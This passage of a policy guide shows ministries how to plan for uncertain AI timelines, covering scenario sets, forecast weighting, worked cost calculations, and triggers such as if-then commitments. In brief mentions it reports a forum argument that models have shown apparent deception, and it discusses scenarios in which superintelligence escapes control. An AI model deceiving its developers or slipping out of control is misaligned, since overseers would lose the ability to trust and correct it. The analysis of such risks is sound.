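| **Jobs:** employment in occupations highly exposed to AI, compared with similar occupations that are less exposed | Awaiting the statistical office | None | The row stays visible so that readers can see what is missing |

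The second panel contains only forecasts.

| Who made it, and when | Event | Probability | Caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, April–May 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | About 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065 | Approximate, because it multiplies the medians of two separate answers |
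| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | Assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development |

The sample dashboard has no overall score and no countdown. A note under the second panel should tell readers not to average the two forecasts, because they are about different events. The hacking row should stay greyed out until someone replaces its result with a newer one. If it is still grey at the next quarterly review, the team should ask the institute for an update or choose another measure.

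## Building scenarios and testing policies against them

A ministry that publishes two incompatible forecasts still has to write a single budget, and a plan built around one forecast could fail badly if the other proved right. Scenarios let planners use both forecasts. Planners describe several futures, work out how a policy would perform in each, and change the policy where it fails.

### How the UK built its scenarios

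The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures that any British department can test its plans against. It updates a set that the office wrote in 2023. The office started from six "critical uncertainties", factors that will strongly shape the future of AI and are hard to predict:

- **Capability:** how fast AI improves, and where it matches or exceeds people.
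- **Distribution:** how many companies and countries can build the best models, and who can afford to use them.
- **Security:** whether AI acts as intended, and how much harm malicious users do with it.
- **Adoption:** how widely people use AI, and how much they let it do alone.
- **Labour displacement:** whether AI mostly replaces workers or mostly helps them.
- **Global cooperation:** whether countries agree on common standards or fall into conflict.

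The 2023 set treated job losses as part of adoption. After reviewers commented, the office separated the two because a firm can use AI heavily without dismissing anyone.

For each uncertainty, the office defined a scale from 1 to 5 between two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. Even a capability score of 1 means AI substantially better than the AI of 2026, though it still struggles with long, open-ended tasks.

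In 2023 the office used two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. It compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations it found implausible or incoherent. If experts decide, for example, that very weak AI could not be in use everywhere, that removes 8 of the 32. The office was left with 13, and experts voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative, so a scenario in the final set was not necessarily likely.

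For 2026, the office kept many of the earlier themes, rewrote every scenario and added a more hopeful one, Augmented Growth. The five scenarios follow three trajectories for AI capability. In the first, AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks by 2030. In the second, it matches most people at most cognitive tasks by then, and in the third, it outperforms experts at virtually all of them.

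| Scenario | Trajectory | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | First | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | First | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | Second | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | Second | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | Third | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The last three of these futures have roughly AGI-level AI by 2030, but their labour markets differ. Unemployment stays stable in Augmented Growth but reaches recession levels in Transformation Economy, where AI is equally capable. Open Frontier has weaker AI than Augmented Growth but displaces more workers. A labour ministry that knew exactly when AGI would arrive would therefore still not know how many people would lose their jobs.

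No scenario combines very capable AI with low adoption. The Government Office for Science accepts that this could happen if legal or organisational barriers persist. A department that thinks it plausible would have to write that scenario itself.

### How departments have used them

The office says that departments across government have used the 2023 scenarios to stress-test policies, and that there is regular demand for them. Its one detailed example is the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted the new set of scenarios. The department kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future. It then asked clinicians, regulators, academics and others in interviews whether the results were credible and what they would mean for patients and staff.

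The department dropped Slow Burn and Open Frontier because it treated highly capable AI as a given and saw the strategic question as how the health system would use it. That assumption is itself a forecast, and dropping the two scenarios removes some useful tests. A hospital plan that relies on AI to work unsupervised might fail in Slow Burn, where AI still needs occasional human intervention. Open Frontier has frequent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, which any hospital should prepare for. The case study explains the department's method but names no policy that changed as a result, so it is better evidence that officials find the scenarios usable than that the scenarios improve decisions.

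### European, Canadian and OECD scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers five scenarios with a European focus, each with two endings. The scenarios differ in whether AI speeds up its own development and whether one developer dominates. In "Plateau", progress slows as developers run out of good training data. In one ending, cheap models spread and most people have time to adapt. In the other, a late breakthrough ends up in a model that anyone can download, somebody removes its safeguards, and automated hacking overwhelms small firms and local governments. The two endings share a history until mid-2027, so a ministry could not use earlier indicators to predict which one to expect.

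To build its scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations narrowed 25 factors to nine yes-or-no questions, which give 512 combinations of answers. It removed those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten types. A rule that excludes one pair of answers removes 128 combinations, so each rule deserves scrutiny. One rule excludes an arms race between the United States and China unless AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. That seems too strict, because governments can start racing when they expect such AI. In 2024, a commission asked Congress for a "Manhattan Project-like program" before such AI existed. The centre also left out futures in which powerful open models cause no large-scale misuse because it considered misuse more relevant to policy, even though it did not think those futures unlikely.

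*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes a one-day workshop held in Ottawa on 26 March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, ran it with the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives took part. The organisers combined five rates of progress, two levels of human control and three degrees of competition among developers, which gave 30 possible scenarios. They chose five, mostly extreme ones, because they thought governments neglected those most.

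In three of the five scenarios, AI far exceeds human abilities by 2030. The organisers skipped futures in which AI stays at about human level, since they expected AGI to lead almost immediately to superintelligence. This makes the set less useful for labour policy, because a labour ministry would need to test its policies against a long period with human-level AI. The set suits security planning better, because it contrasts two rival superintelligences, which could lead to war; a single one under somebody's control, which could lead to tyranny; and one that nobody controls.

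*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, looks only at capability. It describes four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and scores each on the OECD's nine capability scales. If progress continues, AI reaches level 4 of 5 in language and problem solving by 2030, but only level 3 in social interaction and robotics. If it accelerates, AI reaches level 5 on every scale except the two that involve physical skills. Unlike the UK scenarios, these include one in which AI in 2030 is about as capable as it was in late 2025. Judging by the rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index since then, AI has already passed that level, though progress could still stall at a higher one.

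### RAND's crisis exercises

The UK scenarios describe conditions in 2030, and departments can consider them without time pressure. RAND runs exercises in which players advise the US president in the middle of a crisis. According to Rich Girven of RAND, his team ran nine such scenarios 52 times in one year. Each exercise lasted two hours, and together they took more than 1,400 player-hours, or about 13 players per exercise.

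*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of one exercise. Players first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have reached AGI and asks for government support.

The players had all read the same intelligence reports, but their advice depended on how much time they thought they had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who believed that the first country to build it would gain a lasting advantage wanted an aggressive response, so fast that the government would have to bypass its normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with China.

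These results do not prove that the definitions caused the advice, because someone who already favoured confronting China might have adopted the definition that justified it. Predd and colleagues could test this by assigning definitions at random, telling half the groups that AGI means a system as good as an average office worker and the other half that it means one better than any expert. A ministry running its own exercise could do the same, and it should at least state the definition and the time available in the briefing, so that all the players discuss the same event.

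Exercises can also produce practical proposals. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) draws on the problems players ran into during a biological crisis exercise to propose better disease surveillance, monitoring of how dangerous AI spreads, and "playbooks" for officials to follow.

### A retraining fund in three futures

Suppose the UK sets up a retraining fund in 2027, financed from general taxation. It pays for 50,000 people a year to take courses, mostly in coding, and anyone who has lost an office job can apply. The fund is invented, but the labour markets in the table come from the UK scenarios.

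| Scenario | What happens to workers by 2030 | Where the fund fails |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI displaces mainly junior staff in a few sectors. Many take large pay cuts in new careers, and few new kinds of job appear | AI writes nearly all code, so graduates find little coding work. Many applicants need help with lost pay more than a course |
| Augmented Growth | Unemployment is stable and many new jobs appear. Most people keep their jobs, but the work changes | People still in work cannot apply, although some of their jobs become harder and less rewarding |
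| Transformation Economy | From 2029 firms suddenly automate many office jobs. Only half of those displaced find new work, often manual or face to face | There are far too few places, and the courses teach the wrong skills. Young people who never found a first job cannot apply. Tax revenue falls as demand peaks |

In the Transformation Economy scenario, a bigger fund would solve only part of the problem. If a million people lost office jobs over two years, the fund would have training places for one in ten of them. But training everyone would not create more jobs, and if there were work for only half the people who needed it, training would mostly change who got it. The government would also have to pay for income support while income tax receipts were falling.

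The coding courses fail in all three futures, so the ministry can replace them without deciding which future is likely. Courses in checking AI's work might do better, because even Slow Burn has some new jobs in auditing AI. But the same team wrote all the scenarios and may have made the same mistake in each, so the ministry could check these results against the OECD's slower scenario. There, AI still relies on people to define its tasks and review important decisions, so checking AI's work would be useful in that future too.

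Opening the fund to people in work and to first-time jobseekers would fix two more failures at a moderate cost. The right number of places is harder to settle because it depends on how likely each scenario is. Fifty thousand could be too many in Slow Burn and would be far too few in Transformation Economy.

### The dispute over probabilities

The Government Office for Science leaves estimates of likelihood outside the scope of its report, arguing that neither more data nor calculation can resolve this kind of uncertainty. That overstates the case, because a year of data was enough to make the OECD's stall scenario outdated. A better reason for leaving out likelihoods is that the office's five scenarios overlap. The future may combine parts of several or move from one to another, so their probabilities would not need to add up to 100%.

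If scenarios come without probabilities, officials can favour the most comfortable one. Augmented Growth is likely to tempt them because it has an economic boom, stable unemployment and mostly secure AI, and requires the fewest changes to the retraining fund. An official could test a policy against all five scenarios, report that it "works in several", and quietly plan only for Augmented Growth. Others may assume that each of the five has a 20% chance, even though adding a sixth would not make the first five less likely.

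The 2026 scenarios give a fairer picture of what AI might bring than the 2023 set, but they also let officials choose a pleasant future. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which contains the 2023 set, avoided this problem by leaving out any future that was largely benign.

Defenders of scenarios without odds reply that planners routinely prepare for severe events without agreeing on how likely they are. An emergency planner, for example, can write an evacuation plan for a dam failure without settling the odds of one. Cass-Beggs and da Mota apply this reasoning to AI, arguing that even if AGI or superintelligence had only a 5% chance of arriving within five years, the consequences would be so large that a government without plans would be irresponsible.

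The reply works for plans, which are cheap, but less well for a programme that costs billions, where a 5% chance and a 50% chance may justify different amounts of spending. It also relies on a probability, because an official who thought the chance was one in a million could reasonably ignore the warning.

Scenario writers do say how likely outcomes are, but in words rather than numbers. The British office expects frontier AI development to stay highly concentrated, which makes the Open Frontier scenario, where many companies and countries compete, less likely. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call a stall "unlikely" and human control of superintelligence "highly unlikely", at least if superintelligence comes soon. When Hobbs and colleagues asked experts what they expected by 2030, the answers matched the scenarios in which progress slows or continues, though all the experts thought a wide range of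 outcomes plausible. Adding rough probabilities would make these judgments clearer.

A ministry can avoid overlapping stories by assigning probabilities to the trajectories instead. By the end of 2030, the best AI will fall short of most people at most cognitive tasks, match them, or outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Exactly one of these outcomes will occur, so their probabilities must add up to 100%.

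### Weighting the scenarios with a forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel and the AI Futures Project forecast milestones close to, but not exactly the same as, the third trajectory, and their probabilities are very different. A curve fitted to the panel's answers gave about a 4% chance of AGI by 2032, so the table's 4% by 2030 is on the high side. The AI Futures Project gave a 35–65% chance before 2028 of AI that can automate all white-collar work, so the table's 50% by 2030 is on the low side. The other weights in the table are invented.

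| Trajectory by 2030 | Weights based on the panel | Weights based on the AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| First: Slow Burn or Open Frontier | 60% | 15% |
| Second: Augmented Growth or Transformation Economy | 36% | 35% |
| Third: Take-Off | 4% | 50% |

For the retraining fund, the important number is the chance of sudden mass displacement, which happens in Transformation Economy and Take-Off. If the second trajectory is equally likely to lead to either of its scenarios, the panel's weights give

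0.5 × 36% + 4% = 22%,

and the AI Futures Project's weights give about 68%. The even split is a guess about employers, not about AI. If the chance that the second trajectory leads to Transformation Economy is anywhere between 20% and 80%, the panel-based figure ranges from about 11% to 33%. A ministry that trusts the panel should therefore spend more effort on studying how firms would use capable AI than on refining its estimate of when AGI will arrive.

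The ministry can use the weights to settle some decisions despite the disagreement. Suppose that it could pay colleges £50 million to be ready to expand quickly, and that this would prevent £500 million of harm if mass displacement came. The contracts would be worth signing at any probability of mass displacement above 10%, which includes the low end of the panel-based range. A ministry that expects Washington or Beijing to slow AI development should lower the 50%. But even if it added a third trajectory with no chance of mass displacement and weighted all three equally, the AI Futures Project's figure would stay above 10%.

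### Which future is nearer

The British office advises departments to ask what they would have to measure to know which future they were moving towards. The speed of AI progress will be a poor guide for the next two years. In both scenarios on the first trajectory, progress slows only after 2028, so rapid progress in 2027 would be compatible with all five scenarios.

The level that AI reaches may be more informative. On the first trajectory, AI in 2030 can complete software tasks that take an experienced person days, and on the second, tasks that take a month or longer. METR's trends reach tasks that take a working month between February 2027 and July 2028, depending on the starting year. If that happened, it would be evidence against the first trajectory for software, but weaker evidence about other work.

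METR's figures can also help distinguish between the OECD's scenarios, but only roughly. Hobbs and colleagues assume that if progress continues, the time horizon will keep doubling at its current rate, about every seven months for software. If progress accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Starting from GPT-5's horizon of about three and a half hours in August 2025, both scenarios give a horizon of between six and seven hours by February 2026. The actual figure that month was about 12 hours, which is higher than both projections by less than one doubling, and METR's margin of error for a single model can span two doublings. The result is evidence against a stall, but it doesn't show whether progress is continuing or accelerating.

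No capability measure can distinguish Augmented Growth from Transformation Economy, because AI is equally capable in both. The share of displaced workers who find new jobs, which is only half in Transformation Economy, is a more useful measure than entry-level hiring. Entry-level hiring collapses in Transformation Economy, but firms also hire fewer juniors in Slow Burn.

Suppose a ministry considers Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy equally likely, then learns that only half of the people who lost jobs in exposed occupations have found new ones. If it puts the chance of seeing this at 60% in Transformation Economy and 10% in Augmented Growth, the odds move from 1:1 to 6:1, and the probability of Transformation Economy rises from 50% to about 86%. But the evidence would come late, because the large job losses in Transformation Economy start in 2029 and it takes months to find out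 how many people are still looking for work. Colleges that started hiring teachers at that point would be too late for the first wave of applicants.

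## Deciding what to do now and what can wait

Colleges may end up with empty classrooms if they expand now, but they will expand too late if they wait for proof of mass job losses. An official deciding when to start a measure like this needs to know whether it would be worth having if AGI came late or never, and how much it would still help if started late.

### Robust and timeline-contingent policies

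Sarma and colleagues list four robust investments for governments: technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track capability trends, and forums for international coordination. None of these depends on a particular kind of AI, so they would keep their value even if a new approach replaced today's language models.

Strict near-term safety requirements are timeline-contingent because they make sense only if AGI is close. Sarma and colleagues also classify a wait-and-see approach to the workforce as timeline-contingent, since it assumes that AGI is far enough away for a government to watch and react.

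Many policies are robust only up to a certain size. Whatever happens, a government needs some people who can test AI models, but whether it needs 30 or 300 depends partly on how soon the models become dangerous. An official can check a proposal by imagining that it is 2050 and AGI has not arrived. If the measure would still have been worth its cost, it is robust. If only a smaller version would have been worth its cost, the government can start with that and treat the rest as a separate proposal that needs a forecast to support it.

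In May 2026, the World Economic Forum's council on AGI, which Yoshua Bengio co-chairs with the head of Japan's AI safety institute, published a paper called *Timelines and Policy Preparedness*. According to the Forum's summary, *Timelines and Policy Preparedness* argues that uncertainty about when AGI will arrive keeps delaying action, and that policymakers should concentrate on preparation instead of prediction. It recommends scenario planning, "no-regrets" actions and evidence-based governance. This is good advice for policies that are worthwhile whenever AGI arrives, but policymakers need some prediction to judge a policy whose value depends on the date.

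The economist Anton Korinek recommends treating AI policy like an investment portfolio. *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future* (Korinek, 2023) describes three futures: business as usual, AGI in 20 years and AGI in five. He thought each had a better than 10% chance and advised governments to make sure their institutions could cope with all of them. One of his suggestions is a small basic income that a government could increase when necessary.

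A basic income is expensive even when it is small. Paying 50 million adults £10 a month would cost £6 billion a year. But how easily the scheme can expand depends largely on its administrative system, which needs a record of who everyone is and how to pay them. A government could build that system, test it with a single payment, and delay the monthly income until it was needed.

### Matching each measure to its evidence

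For measures that depend on AGI timelines, the government has to decide what evidence to wait for. Sarma and colleagues recommend tying security measures to demonstrated capabilities and labour measures to observed economic effects, and continuing to support research whatever the timeline.

Officials who base security measures on capabilities have to test models before release, which requires access to the models and staff who know how to test them. A demonstrated capability matters only if it changes the level of risk. A model that finds software flaws can help both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them, so officials need to work out which group gains more.

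Capabilities often appear in a weaker form first, which gives an attentive government more time to prepare. The Frontier Model Forum notes that in summer 2024, during a challenge run by the Pentagon research agency DARPA, an AI agent independently found and patched a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database. A government that had responded by improving its own software security would have had about a year and a half before much stronger models appeared in early 2026.

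Sarma and colleagues advise security planners to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would do far more harm than building evaluation capacity too early. This argument is convincing for evaluation, which is fairly cheap, but it does not justify banning the release of certain models, because a ban would cause losses every year until the danger appeared.

Research support should continue at a steady rate because research programmes and training take years, and a government that stops and restarts them wastes much of what it has spent. This argument is stronger for training people than for buying computers. A researcher trained in 2027 will probably still be useful in 2040, but by then the government will have replaced any chips it bought in 2027, probably more than once. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an International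 Monetary Fund (IMF) note by Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), lists rapid obsolescence among the risks of borrowing to invest in AI. Large purchases of computing power are therefore timeline-contingent, although Sarma and colleagues include computing infrastructure in the spending that should continue regardless.

Governments can usually wait to see AI's effects on work before introducing labour measures, provided they have already built the means to deliver them. The IMF note draws on a December 2025 exercise in which about 50 economists, AI experts and IMF staff considered two futures, one with slow and uneven adoption of AI and one with "runaway diffusion". Barhoumi and colleagues conclude that unemployment insurance tied to a person's previous job works less well when jobs disappear quickly. Governments would need payments they could expand quickly, target at vulnerable groups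 and make to people without a formal job. Income tax receipts would also fall as spending rose, so a government should decide in advance how to fund the payments.

Both futures in the exercise assume that by the early 2030s AI can do a wide range of cognitive and manual tasks. A policy that works in both could still be a waste if AI progress stalled. A fast payment system would be useful in that case too, because governments can use one in any deep recession.

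A labour ministry should not wait for average wages to fall before preparing for AGI. In a model that Korinek describes, wages rise at first in all three of his scenarios and collapse only when the economy is close to AGI. The model is a simplification that he presents as an illustration, but it shows how wages could still be rising in 2030 even if AGI arrived in 2031.

Jobs for young people may give an earlier signal. In the IMF exercise's slower future, licensing rules and unions protect older workers, while younger ones are more likely to lose their jobs. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) cites a Stanford study that may already be evidence of this. The study found a 16% relative decline in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to generative AI, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable. Causes other than AI may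 have contributed to the decline.

Waiting to observe AI's effects before acting works only if disruption takes years. Sarma and colleagues accept that if AI quickly automated a broad range of cognitive work, retraining might fail because there would be no comparable jobs to retrain for. The programs a government prepares in advance should therefore include income support as well as retraining.

### Preparing too little and preparing too much

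People who favour early action often argue that preparing too little would do much more harm than preparing too much. If transformative AI arrived in the early 2030s and governments were not ready, dangerous systems could be in use without safeguards. If it arrived in 2050 and governments had prepared in the 2020s, they would have hired experts and built testing facilities earlier than necessary, but both would have been useful in the meantime.

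*We Must Act Now*, a four-sentence statement of July 2026, makes a similar appeal. According to Görgen, more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates. They say that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years, and that governments and industry must start building incentives, guardrails and institutions now. Institutions take a long time to build, so starting early makes sense even if the signatories are wrong about the timing. Some guardrails, however, would be much harder to justify in that case.

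The main objection is that preparing too much can be expensive in ways that are hard to see. Money spent on a speculative danger is not available for present problems. Premature regulation can do further damage, and Sarma and colleagues give several examples:

- Large companies can afford the cost of compliance more easily than start-ups can.
- Barriers to open-source development leave powerful AI in the hands of a few companies.
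- Restrictions may prevent people from using current AI for defence.
- Researchers may never attempt some projects, and nobody can count the inventions that are lost.

Participants in the IMF exercise shared the first concern. Barhoumi and colleagues report that excessively complex rules may favour dominant firms, although inadequate regulation may do so too. Repealing a bad rule later would not bring back the start-ups that had closed because of it.

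These costs are spread over many people and appear slowly, whereas everyone would notice a disaster and ask who had failed to prevent it. Officials may therefore give too much weight to the disaster. The World Economic Forum's council worries about the opposite mistake, that officials will put off acting because they don't know when AGI will arrive. Either mistake is possible, so officials can't assume that the government is too cautious or not cautious enough.

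The objection is much stronger against restrictions than against hiring evaluators. It also exposes a gap in the original argument, because anyone can defend any amount of safety spending by describing a terrible enough outcome. To know when to stop spending, an official has to compare the probability of that outcome with the measure's break-even probability. That calculation should count the side effects of regulation against the measure, as well as the government's own spending.

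### The case for resilience

In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor reject probabilities of extinction as a basis for policy. They want governments to make resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, their main response to catastrophic risks, and to treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal of its own. For example, a hospital that keeps offline copies of its records will recover faster from a cyberattack, whether the attacker used AGI, today's AI or no AI.

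Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic interventions based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Supporters of drastic intervention could reply that relying on resilience would be much worse if AI turned out to be uncontrollable. Both claims could be true, so choosing between the two policies requires judging how likely each case is. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to quantify probabilities, so their forecast leaves room for other outcomes. Their better argument is that resilience is useful whether AI turns out to be a normal technology or an uncontrollable one.

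But resilience helps only with harm that a society can recover from. It offers little protection against permanently losing control of AI, the danger that worries supporters of drastic intervention. A government can invest in resilience to dangers like cyberattacks, fraud and failures of essential services without settling that dispute.

Some of the advice in *AI as Normal Technology* does depend on a timeline. In slides of the same name, published by the World Bank, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to unfold "over decades" and tells policymakers to "improve resilience, promote diffusion", where promoting diffusion means encouraging people and firms to adopt AI. If adoption takes decades, most workers have time to adjust, and countries that adopt AI sooner may become richer sooner. In the IMF exercise's runaway future, rapid adoption causes early job losses and strains public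 finances, so encouraging it could make the transition harder. Promoting diffusion is therefore timeline-contingent, while improving resilience is mostly robust.

A reviewer on the legal site Jotwell notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws against deepfakes, misinformation and other harms from current AI and its near successors. A government can judge those laws without forecasting AGI.

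### A worked decision

A single calculation can combine a forecast and a warning indicator. The numbers below are illustrative and could be in hundreds of millions of euros. A measure costs 10. If AI progress is fast, the measure averts a loss of 40, and if progress is slow, there is no loss to avert.

**Without an indicator.** Acting now costs 10 in every case. Never acting costs 40 multiplied by the chance of fast progress. The two are equal when that chance is

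10 / 40 = 25%.

If the forecast gives fast progress a 20% chance, never acting has an expected cost of 0.20 × 40 = 8. That is less than 10, so the ministry should not act now.

**With an indicator.** Now add an indicator that gives a warning in 70% of fast cases and 20% of slow ones. Out of 100 cases, 20 are fast and 80 are slow. The ministry gets a warning in 14 of the fast cases and 16 of the slow ones, which makes 30 warnings. The probability of fast progress after a warning is

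14 / 30 = 47%.

Without a warning, the probability falls to 6 / 70, or about 9%, which is well below the 25% threshold. A warning raises it well above the threshold.

**The cost of waiting.** If the ministry waits and acts only after a warning, it pays for the measure in 30 cases and suffers the full loss in the six fast cases that the indicator missed:

(30 × 10 + 6 × 40) / 100 = 5.4.

Waiting for the warning reduces the expected cost from 8 to 5.4, so the indicator is worth up to 2.6. This assumes the measure works as well after the warning as before it.

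Now suppose that a measure started after the warning is only half as effective, averting 20 of the 40. After a warning, it saves 0.47 × 20 = 9.3 on average but still costs 10. The ministry would do better to ignore the warning, so the indicator is worth nothing and the expected cost goes back to 8. If the ministry acted on the warning anyway, its expected cost would be 8.2.

**If the forecast is 30%.** Of 100 cases, 30 are now fast and 70 slow. The ministry gets 21 warnings in fast cases and 14 in slow ones, so a warning raises the probability to 21 / 35 = 60%. Late action is now worth taking after a warning, because it saves 12 on average. But the ministry also loses 20 in each of the 21 fast cases where it acts late, and 40 in each of the nine it misses:

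(35 × 10 + 21 × 20 + 9 × 40) / 100 = 11.3.

Acting now costs 10, so it is better than waiting. Never acting would cost 12.

The table gives the expected cost of each choice for these two forecasts and for two more extreme ones.

| Choice | 4% chance of fast progress | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never act | 1.6 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Act now | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait for a warning, if late action is fully effective | 2.7 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 10.5 |
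| Wait for a warning, if late action is half as effective | 3.2 | 8.2 | 11.3 | 17.5 |

The exact forecast matters more when late action is less effective. If late action is fully effective, waiting is the best choice for any forecast between about 9% and 47%, so a ministry has little reason to argue about whether the chance is 20% or 30%. If late action is half as effective, waiting is best only between about 22% and 26%. Below that range, doing nothing is best, and above it, acting now is best.

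### Using the calculation with real forecasts

If "fast" means that AGI arrives within six years, the extreme columns roughly match the forecasts that governments hear. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answers imply a chance of about 4% to 9%, and the AI Futures Project's range for AI that can automate all white-collar work is centred on 50%. The institute also asks its panel when a "rapid AI progress" scenario would arrive, and that question may fit "fast" better than its AGI question.

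If late action is fully effective, a ministry that can't decide which group to believe can wait for a warning fairly safely. The loss from waiting is about 1.1 higher than from the best choice under the 4% forecast, and 0.5 higher under the 50% forecast. If late action is only half as effective, the loss from waiting is 7.5 higher than from acting now under the 50% forecast, so the ministry has to decide how much it trusts each forecast.

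The ministry may instead be able to make late action more effective, as the college contracts in the retraining example would by paying colleges to be ready to expand. In the calculation, raising late action from half to full effectiveness is worth 2.6 at a 20% chance of fast progress and 2.9 at 30%. It is worth nothing at 4%, where the ministry should not act at all, or at 50%, where it should act immediately. A ministry that thought each group equally likely to be right, and treated both figures as rough estimates of the same event, would average them to get 27%. Readiness would then be worth about 3.4, because the ministry doesn't know which group to believe.

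The indicator's success and false alarm rates are the hardest numbers to obtain, because AGI has never arrived and nobody can measure how often an indicator gives a warning before it does. A ministry could ask forecasters, for example, how likely AI would be to complete month-long software projects by 2028 if AGI were going to arrive by 2032, and how likely if it were not. It should also test less favorable rates. If the indicator gave warnings in 50% of fast cases and 30% of slow ones, waiting at a 20% forecast would cost 7.4 even if late action were fully effective, so the indicator would be worth only 0.6 instead of 2.6. The ministry also has to choose the level that counts as a warning. A lower level catches more fast cases but produces more false alarms.

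A ministry should also adjust a forecast for a warning only if the forecast doesn't already reflect it. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. A ministry that adopted the new forecast and then treated the same report as a warning would count the report twice. In the example, one warning raises a 20% chance to 47%, and counting it again would raise it to 75%. The ministry should either start from a forecast made before the warning or use the newer forecast without adjusting it.

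Sarma and colleagues call the difference between AGI in 2027 and AGI in 2030 "a distinction of limited operational consequence". That is true of hiring evaluators, whom a government would want in either case, but not of a measure that takes three years to prepare. If preparation started at the end of 2026, the measure could be ready for AGI in 2030 but not in 2027.

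## Setting triggers and review dates

A ministry that decides to wait for a warning should write down in advance what would count as one and what it will do in response. Otherwise officials will have to argue about both when the news arrives. A trigger can start either a review, in which officials reconsider a plan, or an action, such as releasing money or restricting access to a model. The trigger for a review can be fairly loose, since a mistaken review wastes a few weeks of staff time. A mistaken action can waste millions or keep a useful product off the market, so its trigger has to be much more exact.

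### The argument over automatic triggers

Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for reassessment. They warn against "trip wires" that automatically set off a response, because capability thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people dispute their significance at the time, and the right response depends on circumstances that planners cannot fully foresee. They also note that AI has passed professional examinations and saturated benchmarks that were meant to last for years, yet policy did not change dramatically after any single milestone.

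That history is weak evidence against automatic triggers, because governments had not promised to do anything when AI passed an exam. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses similar history to argue the opposite. It imagines a rule written in 2020 that would have paused AI development if models showed what looked like deception, and argues that models have since done this or come close, so companies should pause now. This is not a fair test either, because the rule was chosen with hindsight, and someone actually writing in 2020 might have asked for evidence of deception outside a laboratory experiment.

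Flood planners use a compromise called adaptive planning. They design several responses in advance and track signposts, which are quantities the plan depends on, such as sea level. When a signpost reaches a set level, they choose among those responses. London's long-term flood plan works this way and allows planners to bring decisions forward if the sea rises faster than expected. The warning signs that the Federation of American Scientists proposes for advanced AI could also serve as signposts, but AI capability is much harder to measure than sea level and can jump when a company releases a new product.

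### If-then commitments

The best-known case for fixing the response in advance comes from Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*. An if-then commitment states that if an AI model has a certain capability, certain protections must be in place, and that the developer will delay the model if they are not ready. Karnofsky helped develop the idea in 2023, so he is an advocate as well as an analyst. His earlier primer, Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), contains an example that shows how exact such a commitment can be:

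- **If** a model could advise a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, so well that this person had more than a 10% chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon,
- **then** the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting that advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model or even keep it.

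People who expect this capability next year and people who think it will never arrive could both agree to the commitment. Sceptics would expect it to cost little more than the tests. The commitment would also give a developer a reason to start building the protections early.

Karnofsky reserves if-then commitments for capabilities that might emerge soon, could plausibly do tens of billions of dollars of damage, and require protections that are hard to put in place. A government can adopt a quick and cheap protection now, without a trigger. The primer adds that if-then commitments suit preventable disasters but are a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents.

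By that standard, most labour policies should have review triggers, but automatic triggers can also work. In the United States, extended unemployment benefits start automatically in a state when its unemployment rate passes a set level. Statisticians already measure the rate, legislators have agreed on the response, and the payments stop when unemployment falls. A government could use an automatic trigger for AI where it had an equally settled measure and a response that was easy to reverse.

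### What happened to the companies' thresholds

AI companies have already tried if-then commitments. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, Anthropic promised in its early policy to pause deployment and development as needed to keep its safety commitments. OpenAI's early framework allowed the company to keep developing a model only if its risk after mitigations was "high" or below, so development had to stop if the risk was "critical".

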